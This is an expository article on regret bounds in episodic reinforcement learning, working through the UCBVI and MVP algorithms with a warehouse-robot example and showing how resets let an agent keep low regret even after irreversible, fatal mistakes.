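# Regret Bounds for Episodic Reinforcement Learning and the Cost of Fatal Mistakes

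## Episodes, resets and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward in an unfamiliar environment. Much of its theory consists of regret bounds. Regret is the difference between the reward the agent would have earned by acting in the best possible way and the reward it earns while learning. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret. The best-studied bounds concern episodic problems, in which the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, then returns to a starting point and begins again, keeping what it has learned.

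The algorithms behind these bounds try more or less everything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this is a bad plan when some mistakes are irreparable. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the agent's dilemma: it cannot neglect an unexplored action, which could lead to paradise, but it cannot risk the action either, because it could lead to disaster. An algorithm that tries everything can still have low regret, even if a mistake can kill the agent, because of how theorists define regret. The agent is restored when the episode ends, so its death counts as one bad episode among thousands. Plaut and colleagues accordingly list periodic resets among the ways theorists assume that every error is recoverable.

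### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) has $S$ states, $A$ actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that this action leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The learning agent does not know $P$, but theorists often assume that it knows the rewards. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) make this assumption in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* and remark that unknown rewards would pose no real difficulty.

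Suppose a simulated robot carries parcels through a warehouse. At each step it can take the long route, which is safe and earns 0.6, or a short cut, which earns 1 but is followed one time in ten by a fall down a stairwell. In the stairwell the robot earns 0 and cannot climb out. The stairwell is a trap, meaning a state with low reward that the agent cannot leave by its own actions. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns an action to every state at every step.

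### Episodes and resets

An episode is a run of $H$ steps. Before each episode, the algorithm chooses a policy using data from earlier episodes. At step $h$, the agent observes its state $s_h$, takes the action $a_h$ that the policy prescribes, receives the reward $r_h$ and moves to state $s_{h+1}$. After step $H$, a reset ends the interaction and returns the agent to the initial state (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*). The initial state may also be random, as long as the agent cannot influence the draw. Nothing the agent does can prevent or alter the reset, so a robot that falls down a stairwell is reset just like one that stays on its feet. Over $K$ episodes, the agent takes $T = KH$ steps in total.

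Resets let the agent get from any state to any other, counting only states it can reach from the start within an episode. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) note in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that the average travel time between any two such states is at most $2H$, because the agent waits at most $H$ steps for the reset and then needs at most $H$ more. Without episodes, theorists have to assume something similar. They use the diameter of the MDP, the expected time of the quickest trip between the two states furthest apart. Belomestny and colleagues observe that the diameter replaces $H$ in the bounds. The warehouse without resets has an infinite diameter because no trip leads out of the stairwell.

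Theorists had reasonable grounds for adopting episodes. Some tasks divide naturally into episodes, and Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. A programmer can restart a simulated robot at any time. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, were interested in repeated work with people, such as tutoring students for exams or handling customer service requests, where the agent operates for a bounded time. Episodes also make algorithms easier to compare. Without resets, two algorithms that act differently at an early step would face different states from then on, and it would be hard to tell bad learning from a bad position. Episodes also make the mathematics easier. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, acknowledge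 this about the version in which transitions change from step to step, and add that practitioners rarely use it because its policies take up $H$ times as much memory.

### Return, value and optimality gap

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H$. The value of a policy is its expected return from a given state and step:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_h + r_{h+1} + \dots + r_H \mid s_h = s \,\right].$$

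Suppose the robot's episodes last 10 steps. If it takes the short cut every time and falls on the third step, its return is 3. If it never falls, its return is 10. The value of this policy at the start is its average return over all possible runs, which is $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^9 \approx 6.51$. Always taking the long route has a value of exactly 6.

A mixture of the two does better, and we can find the best one by working backwards from the last step. On that step the short cut puts no future reward at risk, because no steps remain. On earlier steps the short cut earns an extra 0.4 but has a one-in-ten chance of forfeiting the rest of the episode, so it is better only when the rest is worth less than 4, which is true for the last five steps. The best policy therefore takes the long route five times and then the short cut five times, and its value, $V_1^*$, is about 7.10.

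The optimality gap of a policy is the distance between these two numbers, $V_1^*(s_1) - V_1^{\pi}(s_1)$. It is about 0.58 for the robot that always takes the short cut and 1.10 for the robot that always takes the long route, even though the second robot never falls. The best policy, with a gap of zero, ends 41 percent of its episodes in the stairwell. The risk is worth taking because each episode soon ends in a reset. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the best policy would take the long route 995 times before it ran any risk. The optimality gap measures only lost reward, so falls matter for their own sake only if the reward includes a penalty for them.

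### Regret

Regret is the sum of the optimality gaps over all episodes so far. If $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ and $s_1^k$ the state in which that episode starts, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \right).$$

A robot that takes the short cut for its first 100 episodes and then switches to the best policy has a regret of about 58 from episode 100 onward. Some authors subtract the rewards that the agent actually received instead of the value of its policy. The two versions differ only by luck, which averages out. RL Theory's *Introduction* and the lecture notes that follow it bound the accumulated luck, with probability $1-\delta$, by $H\sqrt{K \ln(1/\delta)/2}$.

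With rewards between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed $H$, so even the worst algorithm has a regret of at most $KH$. A bound is informative only if it grows more slowly than $K$. Such regret is called sublinear, and the average loss per episode, $\mathrm{Regret}(K)/K$, then tends to zero. For example, if an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most $20\sqrt{K}$, the total is at most 200 after 100 episodes, or 2 per episode, and at most 20,000 after a million, or 0.02 per episode. The total can grow without limit while the average shrinks. A single fatal episode adds at most $H$ to the total and so at most $H/K$ to the average, which is 0.00001 for the robot over a million episodes.

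### Conventions that change the bounds

Papers scale rewards in two ways. Azar and colleagues let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so that a return is at most $H$. Others, including Foster and Rakhlin (2023) in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, cap the whole return at 1. Dividing every reward by $H$ converts the first scale to the second and turns the robot's 7.10 into 0.71. But capping the return also allows problems that this division cannot produce. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* that it allows "spiky" rewards, where a single step may give a reward of 1 and all the others 0.

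Transition probabilities can also either stay the same throughout an episode or vary from step to step. In the warehouse, the odds of falling are the same at every step, although the best policy still changes as the end approaches. In other models, each step has its own transition probabilities $P_h$, so the agent has to learn about each state separately at each step, as if there were $HS$ states. Belomestny and colleagues attribute an extra factor of $\sqrt{H}$ in the regret to this.

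For large $K$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the lowest regret that an algorithm can guarantee in every such MDP is as follows.

| | Same transitions at every step | Transitions vary by step |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward between 0 and 1 | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | $H\sqrt{HSAK}$ |
| Whole return at most 1 | $\sqrt{SAK}$ | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ |

With 20 states, 5 actions and a million episodes, $\sqrt{SAK}$ is 10,000, an average loss of 0.01 per episode when the return is at most 1. If the transitions vary over 100 steps, the average loss is 0.1. The condition that $K$ be large can be severe, since the bound of Azar and colleagues reaches its best form only when $T \ge H^3S^3A$, which is 400 million episodes for these numbers. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Du and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement for transitions that vary by step.

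Papers in this literature use $T$ inconsistently. Belomestny and colleagues use it for the number of steps and write the bound in the table's upper right corner as $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, while Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use it for the number of episodes and write the same bound as $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$. Foster and Rakhlin, who also use it for the number of episodes, warn readers to take care when comparing results.

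### Optimism

Sublinear regret requires exploration, even in a problem with a single state and one step per episode. Such a problem is called a bandit, and its actions are called arms. Foster and Rakhlin describe a bandit with two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is better by 1/4 on average. A greedy algorithm tries each arm once, then always plays the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, arm 2 gives nothing on its first trial, and the algorithm never plays it again. It then loses 1/4 per episode on average, so its expected regret grows in proportion to $K$.

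An optimistic algorithm acts as if each arm were as good as the data plausibly allow. It adds to each arm's average reward a bonus that shrinks as that arm is tried more often, and plays the arm with the highest sum. In the version that Foster and Rakhlin analyse, the bonus after $n$ trials is $\sqrt{2\ln(2K^2A/\delta)/n}$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For two arms, $K = 100{,}000$ rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $7.4/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose each arm has been tried once and arm 2 gave no reward. The sums are then 7.9 for arm 1 and 7.4 for arm 2, so the algorithm plays arm 1. This second trial cuts arm 1's bonus to 5.2 and its sum to 5.7, so the algorithm returns to arm 2, which the greedy algorithm had stopped playing.

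The same bonus limits the loss. With probability 0.95, every arm's true average lies within one bonus of its observed average in all rounds at once. If so, the algorithm can prefer the worse arm only while twice that arm's bonus is at least 1/4, the true difference between the arms. Twice the bonus falls below 1/4 after about 3,500 trials of that arm. The total loss over 100,000 rounds therefore stays below 900, whereas an algorithm stuck on arm 1 would lose 25,000.

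Occasional random choices would also fix the greedy algorithm in a bandit, but they can be impractical when the reward depends on many steps. Foster and Rakhlin describe a chain of states where one of two actions leads onward, the other ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the far end. For a chain of 30 steps, random choices reach that reward about once in a billion episodes. Optimism directs the search because its bonus raises the estimated value of untried actions and of the states that lead to them. UCBVI, the optimistic algorithm of Azar and colleagues, assigns a value of $H$, the highest possible return, to any action it has never taken in a given state. If that action might either double the reward or kill the agent, UCBVI assumes the best until the agent has tried it.

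## How an optimistic algorithm earns its regret bound

UCBVI's estimate of a doubtful action's value stays at its maximum until the agent has tried the action many times, and then falls slowly. The regret bound comes from adding up how far the estimates exceed the true values as the agent learns.

UCBVI stands for "upper confidence bound value iteration". Value iteration is the standard way to solve an MDP with known transition probabilities. It works backwards from the last step, as in the warehouse example, and computes the best achievable value of every state at every step. UCBVI does the same with estimated probabilities and adds a bonus to the value of each action.

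### One episode of UCBVI

Before episode $k$, UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities from counts. Let $N_k(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $N_k(s,a,s')$ the number of those times that it arrived in $s'$. The estimate is

$$\hat P_k(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N_k(s,a,s')}{N_k(s,a)}.$$

If the robot has taken the short cut 50 times and fallen 6 times, the estimated probability of a fall is 0.12. The counts include every step of every episode because the probability of falling is the same at each step.

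UCBVI then sets the value after the last step to zero, $V_{k,H+1} = 0$, and works backwards from $h = H$ to $h = 1$:

$$Q_{k,h}(s,a) = \min\Big\{ Q_{k-1,h}(s,a),\; H,\; r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_k(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k,h+1}(s') + b_k(s,a) \Big\},$$

$$V_{k,h}(s) = \max_a Q_{k,h}(s,a).$$

The third entry in the minimum is the reward, plus the estimated average value of the next state, plus the bonus $b_k$. No return can exceed $H$, so the algorithm clips larger estimates to $H$. The first entry prevents an estimate from rising from one episode to the next. Untried actions keep the value $H$.

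During the episode, the agent acts greedily, taking the action with the highest $Q_{k,h}$ in each state. It makes no random choices, so all of its exploration comes from the bonus. After the episode, UCBVI updates the counts and repeats the calculation, which according to Azar and colleagues takes about as much computation as solving an MDP with known probabilities.

### The simple bonus

Azar and colleagues give two versions of the bonus. The simple one is

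$$b_k(s,a) = \frac{7HL}{\sqrt{N_k(s,a)}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{5SAT}{\delta}.$$

The bonus has to be at least as large as the error that UCBVI makes by averaging the next state's value with $\hat P_k$ instead of $P$. That value lies between 0 and $H$, so the error scales with $H$. The average of $N$ independent samples typically misses the truth by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The factor $L$ makes the bonus large enough for every state, action and step at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is logarithmic, so doubling $T$ adds only about 0.7 to it. The constant 7 is there to simplify the proof. Belomestny and colleagues use 2, and the square root of a similar logarithm, in a version where the transitions vary by step.

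The product of these factors is large even in the warehouse, which has two states (the aisle and the stairwell), two actions and 10 steps. For a million episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, $L$ is about 22 and the bonus is about $1{,}550/\sqrt{N}$. It drops below 10, the highest possible return, only after about 24,000 trials. Until then UCBVI values the short cut at 10, even if the robot fell every time. UCBVI is given the stairwell's reward of 0 but must learn from experience that no action leads out, so it also values the stairwell at 10 until the robot has tried each action there thousands of times.

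### Estimates that are never too low

The proof begins by showing that, with high probability, $V_{k,h}(s) \ge V_h^*(s)$ for every state, step and episode. This is the formal meaning of optimism. The argument runs backwards through the episode. After the last step both values are zero. Suppose the inequality holds at step $h+1$, and write $Q_h^*(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ at step $h$ and acting in the best possible way afterwards. If neither the clipping nor the previous estimate determines the minimum, then

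$$Q_{k,h}(s,a) - Q_h^*(s,a) \;\ge\; b_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \big(\hat P_k(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, V_{h+1}^*(s').$$

The rewards have cancelled, and replacing $V_{k,h+1}$ with the smaller $V_{h+1}^*$ can only lower the right-hand side. The sum is then the error in the average of one fixed function, $V_{h+1}^*$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can be from its expected value, shows that the bonus outweighs this error, so the right-hand side is at least zero. Clipping preserves optimism because $Q_h^*$ never exceeds $H$ and the previous episode's estimate was also optimistic.

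Because $V^*$ is a fixed function, though unknown, Azar and colleagues need only one number to be accurate for each state and action, the average of $V^*$. UCRL2, an earlier optimistic algorithm, builds a confidence region around the whole estimated distribution over next states. That involves $S$ uncertain numbers for each state and action, and it adds a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ to the regret that Azar and colleagues avoid.

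### From an episode's gap to a sum of bonuses

Since the estimate at the start of the episode is at least $V_1^*$, it can take the place of $V_1^*$ in the optimality gap:

$$V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \;\le\; V_{k,1}(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k).$$

The right-hand side no longer involves the unknown best policy. Its two terms are UCBVI's estimate of the value of $\pi_k$, the policy the agent follows, and that policy's true value. A policy can therefore have a large gap only if UCBVI greatly overestimates its value, and large overestimates come from actions with few trials. On average, following such a policy leads the agent to try those actions, which raises their counts.

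To make this precise, let $\Delta_h = V_{k,h}(s_h) - V_h^{\pi_k}(s_h)$ be the overestimate at the state that the agent reaches at step $h$. The estimate and the true value both contain the reward for that step, so it cancels, and what remains is

$$\Delta_h \;\le\; b_h + m_h + \varepsilon_h + \Delta_{h+1}.$$

Here $b_h$ is the bonus for the action taken, and $m_h$ is the error from averaging $V_{k,h+1}$ with the estimated probabilities. The noise $\varepsilon_h$ is the difference between the expected overestimate at the next state and the overestimate at the state that occurred, so it is zero on average. Applying the inequality at each step in turn gives a sum over the episode. The sum stops at step $H$ because the episode then resets and there is no later value to overestimate.

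The term $m_h$ is hard to bound because UCBVI computes $V_{k,h+1}$ from the same data as $\hat P_k$. The two are therefore not independent, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Belomestny and colleagues give a short proof that bounds the term by $H$ times the error of the whole estimated distribution, but this brings back the factor $\sqrt{S}$. Azar and colleagues split $V_{k,h+1}$ into $V_{h+1}^*$ and the difference $V_{k,h+1} - V_{h+1}^*$. The error from $V_{h+1}^*$ is again no larger than the bonus. The error from the difference is a product of two quantities that both shrink with more data, and Azar and colleagues show that it is at most $\Delta_{h+1}/H$ plus further noise and a term of order $SH^2L/N$.

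As a result, each step can multiply the later overestimate by up to $1 + 1/H$. Over $H$ steps, the overestimate grows by a factor of at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is less than $e \approx 2.72$. An episode's gap is therefore at most $e$ times the sum of the noise, the terms in $1/N$ and twice the bonuses.

### Adding up the bonuses

The last step is to sum over all episodes. If the agent takes a given action in a given state $n$ times, the bonuses for those visits are proportional to

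$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt 3} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \;<\; 2\sqrt n.$$

The sum is 18.6 for 100 visits and 198.5 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many visits make it only about ten times as large. The $T$ visits are divided among $SA$ state-action pairs. The total over all pairs is largest when each pair has the same number of visits, and it is then at most $SA \cdot 2\sqrt{T/(SA)} = 2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $HL$ gives a regret of order $HL\sqrt{SAT}$, which equals $H^{3/2}L\sqrt{SAK}$.

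The other terms matter less. The noise can be positive or negative and mostly cancels, leaving a total of order $H\sqrt{TL}$ that does not depend on $S$ or $A$. The terms in $1/N$ add up to a logarithm, because $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ grows like $\ln n$. But UCBVI updates its bonuses only between episodes, so several visits in one episode can have the same large bonus. Azar and colleagues therefore set aside the episodes that pass through rarely visited states and actions, and bound their number.

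The result is their Theorem 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) \;\le\; 20\,H^{3/2} L \sqrt{SAK} + 250\,H^2S^2A\,L^2, \qquad L = \ln\frac{5HSAT}{\delta}.$$

The first term grows like $\sqrt K$, apart from the logarithm, and the second hardly grows at all, so the regret is sublinear in $K$. But the constants are so large that, for the warehouse robot, Theorem 1 improves on the trivial bound $KH$ only after about 38 million episodes. Before then, the bound is compatible with any behaviour, including a fall on the first step of every episode.

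### A bonus based on variance

The simple bonus is sized for a next-state value that could be anything from 0 to $H$. Usually the value varies much less. On the long route the robot is certain to stay in the aisle, so the value does not vary. If the robot takes the short cut on the first step and acts optimally afterwards, its next state is worth about 6.5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so the value has a standard deviation of 1.9.

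The second version of UCBVI replaces the range with an estimate of this variation. Its bonus relies on Bernstein's inequality, which gives a tighter limit than Hoeffding's when the variance is small:

$$b_{k,h}(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{8L\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_k}(V_{k,h+1})}{N_k(s,a)}} + \frac{14HL}{3N_k(s,a)} + \sqrt{\frac{8\,c_{k,h}(s,a)}{N_k(s,a)}}.$$

The first term contains the variance of the next state's estimated value. The second is a correction for small samples and shrinks quickly. The third is needed because the estimated values can all be too high and still vary less than the true values. If UCBVI values every state at 10, for example, the estimated variance is zero. The quantity $c_{k,h}$ is at most $H^2$ and falls as the agent revisits the possible next states.

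The third term complicates the proof of optimism. To show that it is large enough, Azar and colleagues first show that $V_{k,h+1}$ is close to $V_{h+1}^*$, using a separate regret bound for each state and step. For this argument, the estimates must never rise, so the algorithm takes the minimum of each new estimate and the previous episode's. The latest overestimate at a state is then no larger than the average of the earlier ones, which is the regret accumulated there divided by the number of visits.

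The saving in regret comes from the law of total variance. Applied step by step, it shows that the variances of the next state's value, added up over an episode, have an expected total equal to the variance of the return:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{Var}\big(V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, a_h\big)\Big] = \mathrm{Var}_\pi\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big) \;\le\; H^2.$$

For a robot that always takes the shortcut, both sides equal 11.6. The simple bonus in effect allows for a variance of $H^2 = 100$ at each of the ten steps, or 1,000 in total.

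The proof turns this into a regret bound with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/N}$ over all $T$ steps is at most the square root of the summed variances times the square root of the summed $1/N$. The summed $1/N$ is of order $SA\ln T$. If every step had a variance of $H^2$, the variances would sum to $KH^3$ and the product would be of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}$, as before. The law of total variance limits the summed variances to about $KH^2$, which reduces the product to $H\sqrt{SAK}$. Errors at different steps of an episode therefore accumulate as if they were independent, in proportion to $\sqrt H$ rather than $H$.

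Theorem 2 of Azar and colleagues gives the bound in full. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) \;\le\; 30\,HL\sqrt{SAK} + 2500\,H^2S^2A\,L^2 + 4H^{3/2}\sqrt{KL}.$$

For large $K$, provided that $SA \ge H$, this bound is of the optimal order, $H\sqrt{SAK}$. $K$ must be large because of the second term, which is ten times larger than in Theorem 1. For the warehouse robot, that term keeps the bound above the trivial bound $KH$ for about 200 million episodes, so this theorem takes longer than Theorem 1 to become informative, despite its better growth rate.

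The algorithm is much less conservative than its regret bound. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 10 is at most 25, so over a million episodes in the warehouse, the new bonus drops below 10 within 255 trials of an action. The simple bonus takes 24,000 trials.

### Removing the requirement that K be large

The large second term comes from the split between $V^*$ and the difference $V_{k,h+1} - V_{h+1}^*$. Zhang, Chen, Lee and Du explain in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that the difference cannot be small early in learning, when the estimates are still far above $V^*$. They avoid the split with a modified version of another optimistic algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), for MDPs whose transitions vary by step.

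MVP also plans backwards with a variance-based bonus, but it updates its estimates far less often. When the number of visits to a combination of state, action and step reaches a power of two, MVP re-estimates that combination's transition probabilities from the latest half of those visits. In a million episodes this happens about 20 times for each combination, whereas UCBVI re-estimates after every episode.

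Because updates are rare, the proof can handle the dependence between $\hat P_k$ and $V_{k,h+1}$ directly. If the times of all updates were fixed in advance, the values at step $h+1$ would depend only on data from step $h+1$ onwards. Those data are independent of the transition data at step $h$, so standard inequalities would apply. The update times are not fixed in advance, so the proof has to cover every possible schedule. Zhang and colleagues show that there are at most $(4SAHK)^{SAH\log_2 K + 1}$ schedules, a huge number, but only its logarithm enters the bound. If MVP updated after every episode, the number of possible schedules would be exponential in $K$ and the bound would be too loose.

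They prove that for every $K \ge 1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\min\left\{ \sqrt{SAH^3K\,\log^5\frac{SAHK}{\delta}},\; HK \right\}.$$

UCBVI needs $K \ge S^3AH^3$ to reach the same order of regret in this setting. MVP is thus optimal for every $K$ up to constant and logarithmic factors, but these are very large. The proof relies on the trivial bound $HK$ until $K$ passes a threshold of about four trillion episodes for an MDP the size of the warehouse.

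The result also does not carry over to the warehouse, where the transitions are the same at every step. An algorithm for that case should pool data from all steps, but then the data used to estimate later values are no longer separate from the data used to estimate transitions at step $h$. Zhang and colleagues leave this case open. Zhou and colleagues study it for returns of at most 1, but their bound still takes its best form only after a number of episodes that grows as a power of $S$ and $A$.

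### Smaller constants

In *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) keep the algorithm and most of the proof, and try to make every constant as small as possible. Their simple bonus is $2HL/\sqrt N$ instead of $7HL/\sqrt N$. In the variance-based bonus, they reduce the 8 in the first term to 4 and the 14 in the second to 7. They drop the bonus at the last step, where there is nothing to learn because the rewards are known, and start the estimate for step $h$ at $H-h+1$, the maximum total reward from the remaining steps.

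They also find two small errors in the original paper. The published bounds omit the factor of $e$ that arises because overestimates are magnified, and the simple bound reaches its stated order only when $T$ is at least of order $H^2S^3A$, not $HS^3A$ as published. The table compares the constants after restoring the missing $e$.

| Bonus | Term in the bound | 2017 constant, with $e$ | 2025 constant |
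|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | $H^{3/2}L\sqrt{SAK}$ | 54 | 27 |
| Simple | $H^2S^2AL^2$ | 680 | 7.2 |
| Variance-based | $HL\sqrt{SAK}$ | 82 | 65 |
| Variance-based | $H^2S^2AL^2$ | 6,800 | 1,700 |

The constants in the theorems improve the leading term of the simple bound by a factor of two, not the factor of ten that Drago and colleagues report. The larger gain is in the second term. For the warehouse robot, the corrected 2017 bound falls below $KH$ only after about 190 million episodes, and the 2025 bound after about 23 million. The smaller bonus also shortens exploration, because it drops below 10 after about 2,400 trials of an action instead of 24,000.

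In simulations on randomly generated MDPs with 3 states, 3 actions and 5 or 10 steps, both variance-based versions of UCBVI had much lower regret than MVP or UCBVI with the simple bonus. The regret of those last two only began to level off towards a million episodes. The simulations also included RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem in which a swimmer does best by swimming against the current to the far side. With 5 states and 10 steps, the refined variance-based bonus cut regret by a factor of 1.87 compared with the original. MVP's regret was still growing roughly in proportion to the number of episodes when the simulation ended.

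MVP probably performed poorly because its bonus multiplies the standard deviation of the next state's value by about 51, compared with 2.8 for UCBVI and 2 for the refined version (each also includes a logarithm). The comparison does not directly test the theorem, because Drago and colleagues made MVP pool its counts across steps to make the comparison fair, and the proof by Zhang and colleagues does not cover that version. The tests were also small, with ten runs for each random setting and four for RiverSwim. Still, the algorithms' ranking in these simulations was nearly the reverse of the order in which the theorems remove the requirement of large $K$.

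## What the reset and the reward cap do in the proof

UCBVI's regret bound relies on two features of episodes that are easy to confuse. The reward cap limits each episode's return to $H$, and the reset prevents earlier mistakes from worsening the state in which an episode starts. The proof uses the cap throughout and hardly uses the reset, but without the reset, low regret no longer means that the agent has done well.

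### Where the cap enters

UCBVI gives untried actions the value $H$, which is guaranteed to be optimistic only because no return exceeds $H$. If returns had no upper limit, no finite starting value would be guaranteed to be optimistic.

The cap also sets the size of the bonus, through Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-p$, the average of $N$ independent quantities between 0 and $H$ is within

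$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2N}}$$

of its expected value. For $H = 10$, a hundred trials and $p = 0.05$, the margin is about 1.4. If a state could be worth anything up to 1,000, the same hundred trials would leave a margin of 136, and the bonus would have to cover it.

The total noise from random transitions stays of order $H\sqrt{TL}$ only because no noise term exceeds $H$. This bound comes from Azuma's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but allows the terms of the sum to depend on earlier events. For a million episodes of 10 steps, the bound is about 32,000 without the logarithm, whereas the terms would add up to 100 million if each had its largest possible value.

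With probability $\delta$ the confidence bounds fail, and the proof then doesn't limit how badly the agent behaves, but its regret is still at most $KH$ because no episode can lose more than $H$. The expected regret is therefore at most the regret bound plus $\delta K H$, and setting $\delta = 1/K$ reduces the extra term to $H$. This choice increases the regret bound only slightly, because $\delta$ affects it only through a logarithm. For the warehouse robot and a million episodes, going from $\delta = 0.05$ to one in a million raises the $L$ in the bonus from 22 to 33. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, use the same argument for a version of UCBVI that runs without episodes.

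The cap allows severe penalties, but they weaken the bound. Azar and colleagues note that one can rescale rewards from any other bounded range to fit the cap. If a death counted as −10,000 and every other reward lay between 0 and 1, rescaling would multiply the whole bound by 10,001.

### Regret from wherever the episode begins

In the model of Azar and colleagues, the environment chooses each episode's starting state, which "may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next". Regret compares the agent's policy with the best policy from that state. The proof does not require the state to be good or independent of the agent's earlier actions. UCBVI's estimates are optimistic at every state, and the sum of overestimates stops at step $H$ because the value counts only $H$ steps of reward.

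The theorem therefore still holds if we remove the reset and start each episode in the state where the previous one ended. An episode is then a block of $H$ steps in one continuous run. Suppose the warehouse robot falls down the stairwell in its third block. The fourth block begins in the stairwell, where the best policy and the robot both earn 0. The optimality gap is zero in that block and in every later one, so the robot's regret stops growing even though it never delivers another parcel.

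The theorem of He and colleagues covers a continuous life of this kind. They study discounted MDPs, in which a reward $n$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^n$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is below 1. Future rewards then add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which takes over the role of $H$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 10. At each step, regret grows by the difference between the best value from the current state and the value of the agent's own policy:

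$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( V^*(s_t) - V_t^{\pi}(s_t) \big).$$

For large $T$ and enough state-action pairs, He and colleagues bound this sum by order $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$, up to logarithmic factors, and prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better order. They do not assume that the agent can escape from bad states. They note that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and stay there, so neither this kind of regret bound nor the related sample-complexity guarantees ensure that it learns a good policy. They call this a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs.

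Plaut and colleagues describe this approach as defining regret relative to prior errors, and object that an agent counts as successful even after it enters a state of permanently low reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point about asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to eventually act as well as possible from wherever it is. All actions in a trap are equally bad, so they are all optimal by this standard.

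A robot can even reach the trap with zero regret. Suppose it knows from the start how likely it is to fall, and its blocks last 10 steps. The best policy for a single block takes the short cut on the last five steps and ends in the stairwell 41 percent of the time. This is the right policy with resets, but without them the robot lasts 2.4 blocks on average and earns about 17 in total, however long it runs. Its regret is still zero because it follows the best ten-step policy in every block. A robot that always takes the long route earns 6,000 over a thousand blocks but has a regret of about 1,100. Leike observes that when an agent cannot recover from mistakes, even the optimal policy for discounted rewards can lose a fixed amount per step, because it is short-sighted.

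To separate the two kinds of loss, let $W_k$ be the expected reward in block $k$ of an agent that has acted in the best possible way since the very first step, with the whole run in view. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(W_k - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(W_k - V_1^*(s_1^k)\big) + \mathrm{Regret}(K).$$

The left-hand side is the agent's total loss compared with an agent that never made a mistake. UCBVI's theorem bounds only the last term. The middle sum depends on the states where the blocks begin. With resets, the agent's past does not affect those states, so $W_k$ equals $V_1^*(s_1^k)$ on average and the middle sum vanishes. Without resets, this sum can be almost as large as $KH$. For the robot that knows the odds, it accounts for the entire loss of nearly 6,000. Plaut and colleagues use a similar split, into state-based and action-based regret, to prove their guarantee.

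Leike proves conditions under which the middle sum is harmless. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows the worst possible policy until step $t$ and the best one afterwards has a value at step $t$ that approaches, as $t$ grows, the value of an agent that acted well all along. If the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets some conditions, an agent that eventually acts as well as possible from its current situation has sublinear regret compared with an agent that never made a mistake. The warehouse without resets is not recoverable, because a robot in the stairwell is just as far behind at a late step as at an early one.

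Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish regret along the learner's trajectory from regret along the optimal policy's trajectory. In their extreme case, only the next reward counts, so an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret along its own trajectory, even if it never moves to the states with large rewards.

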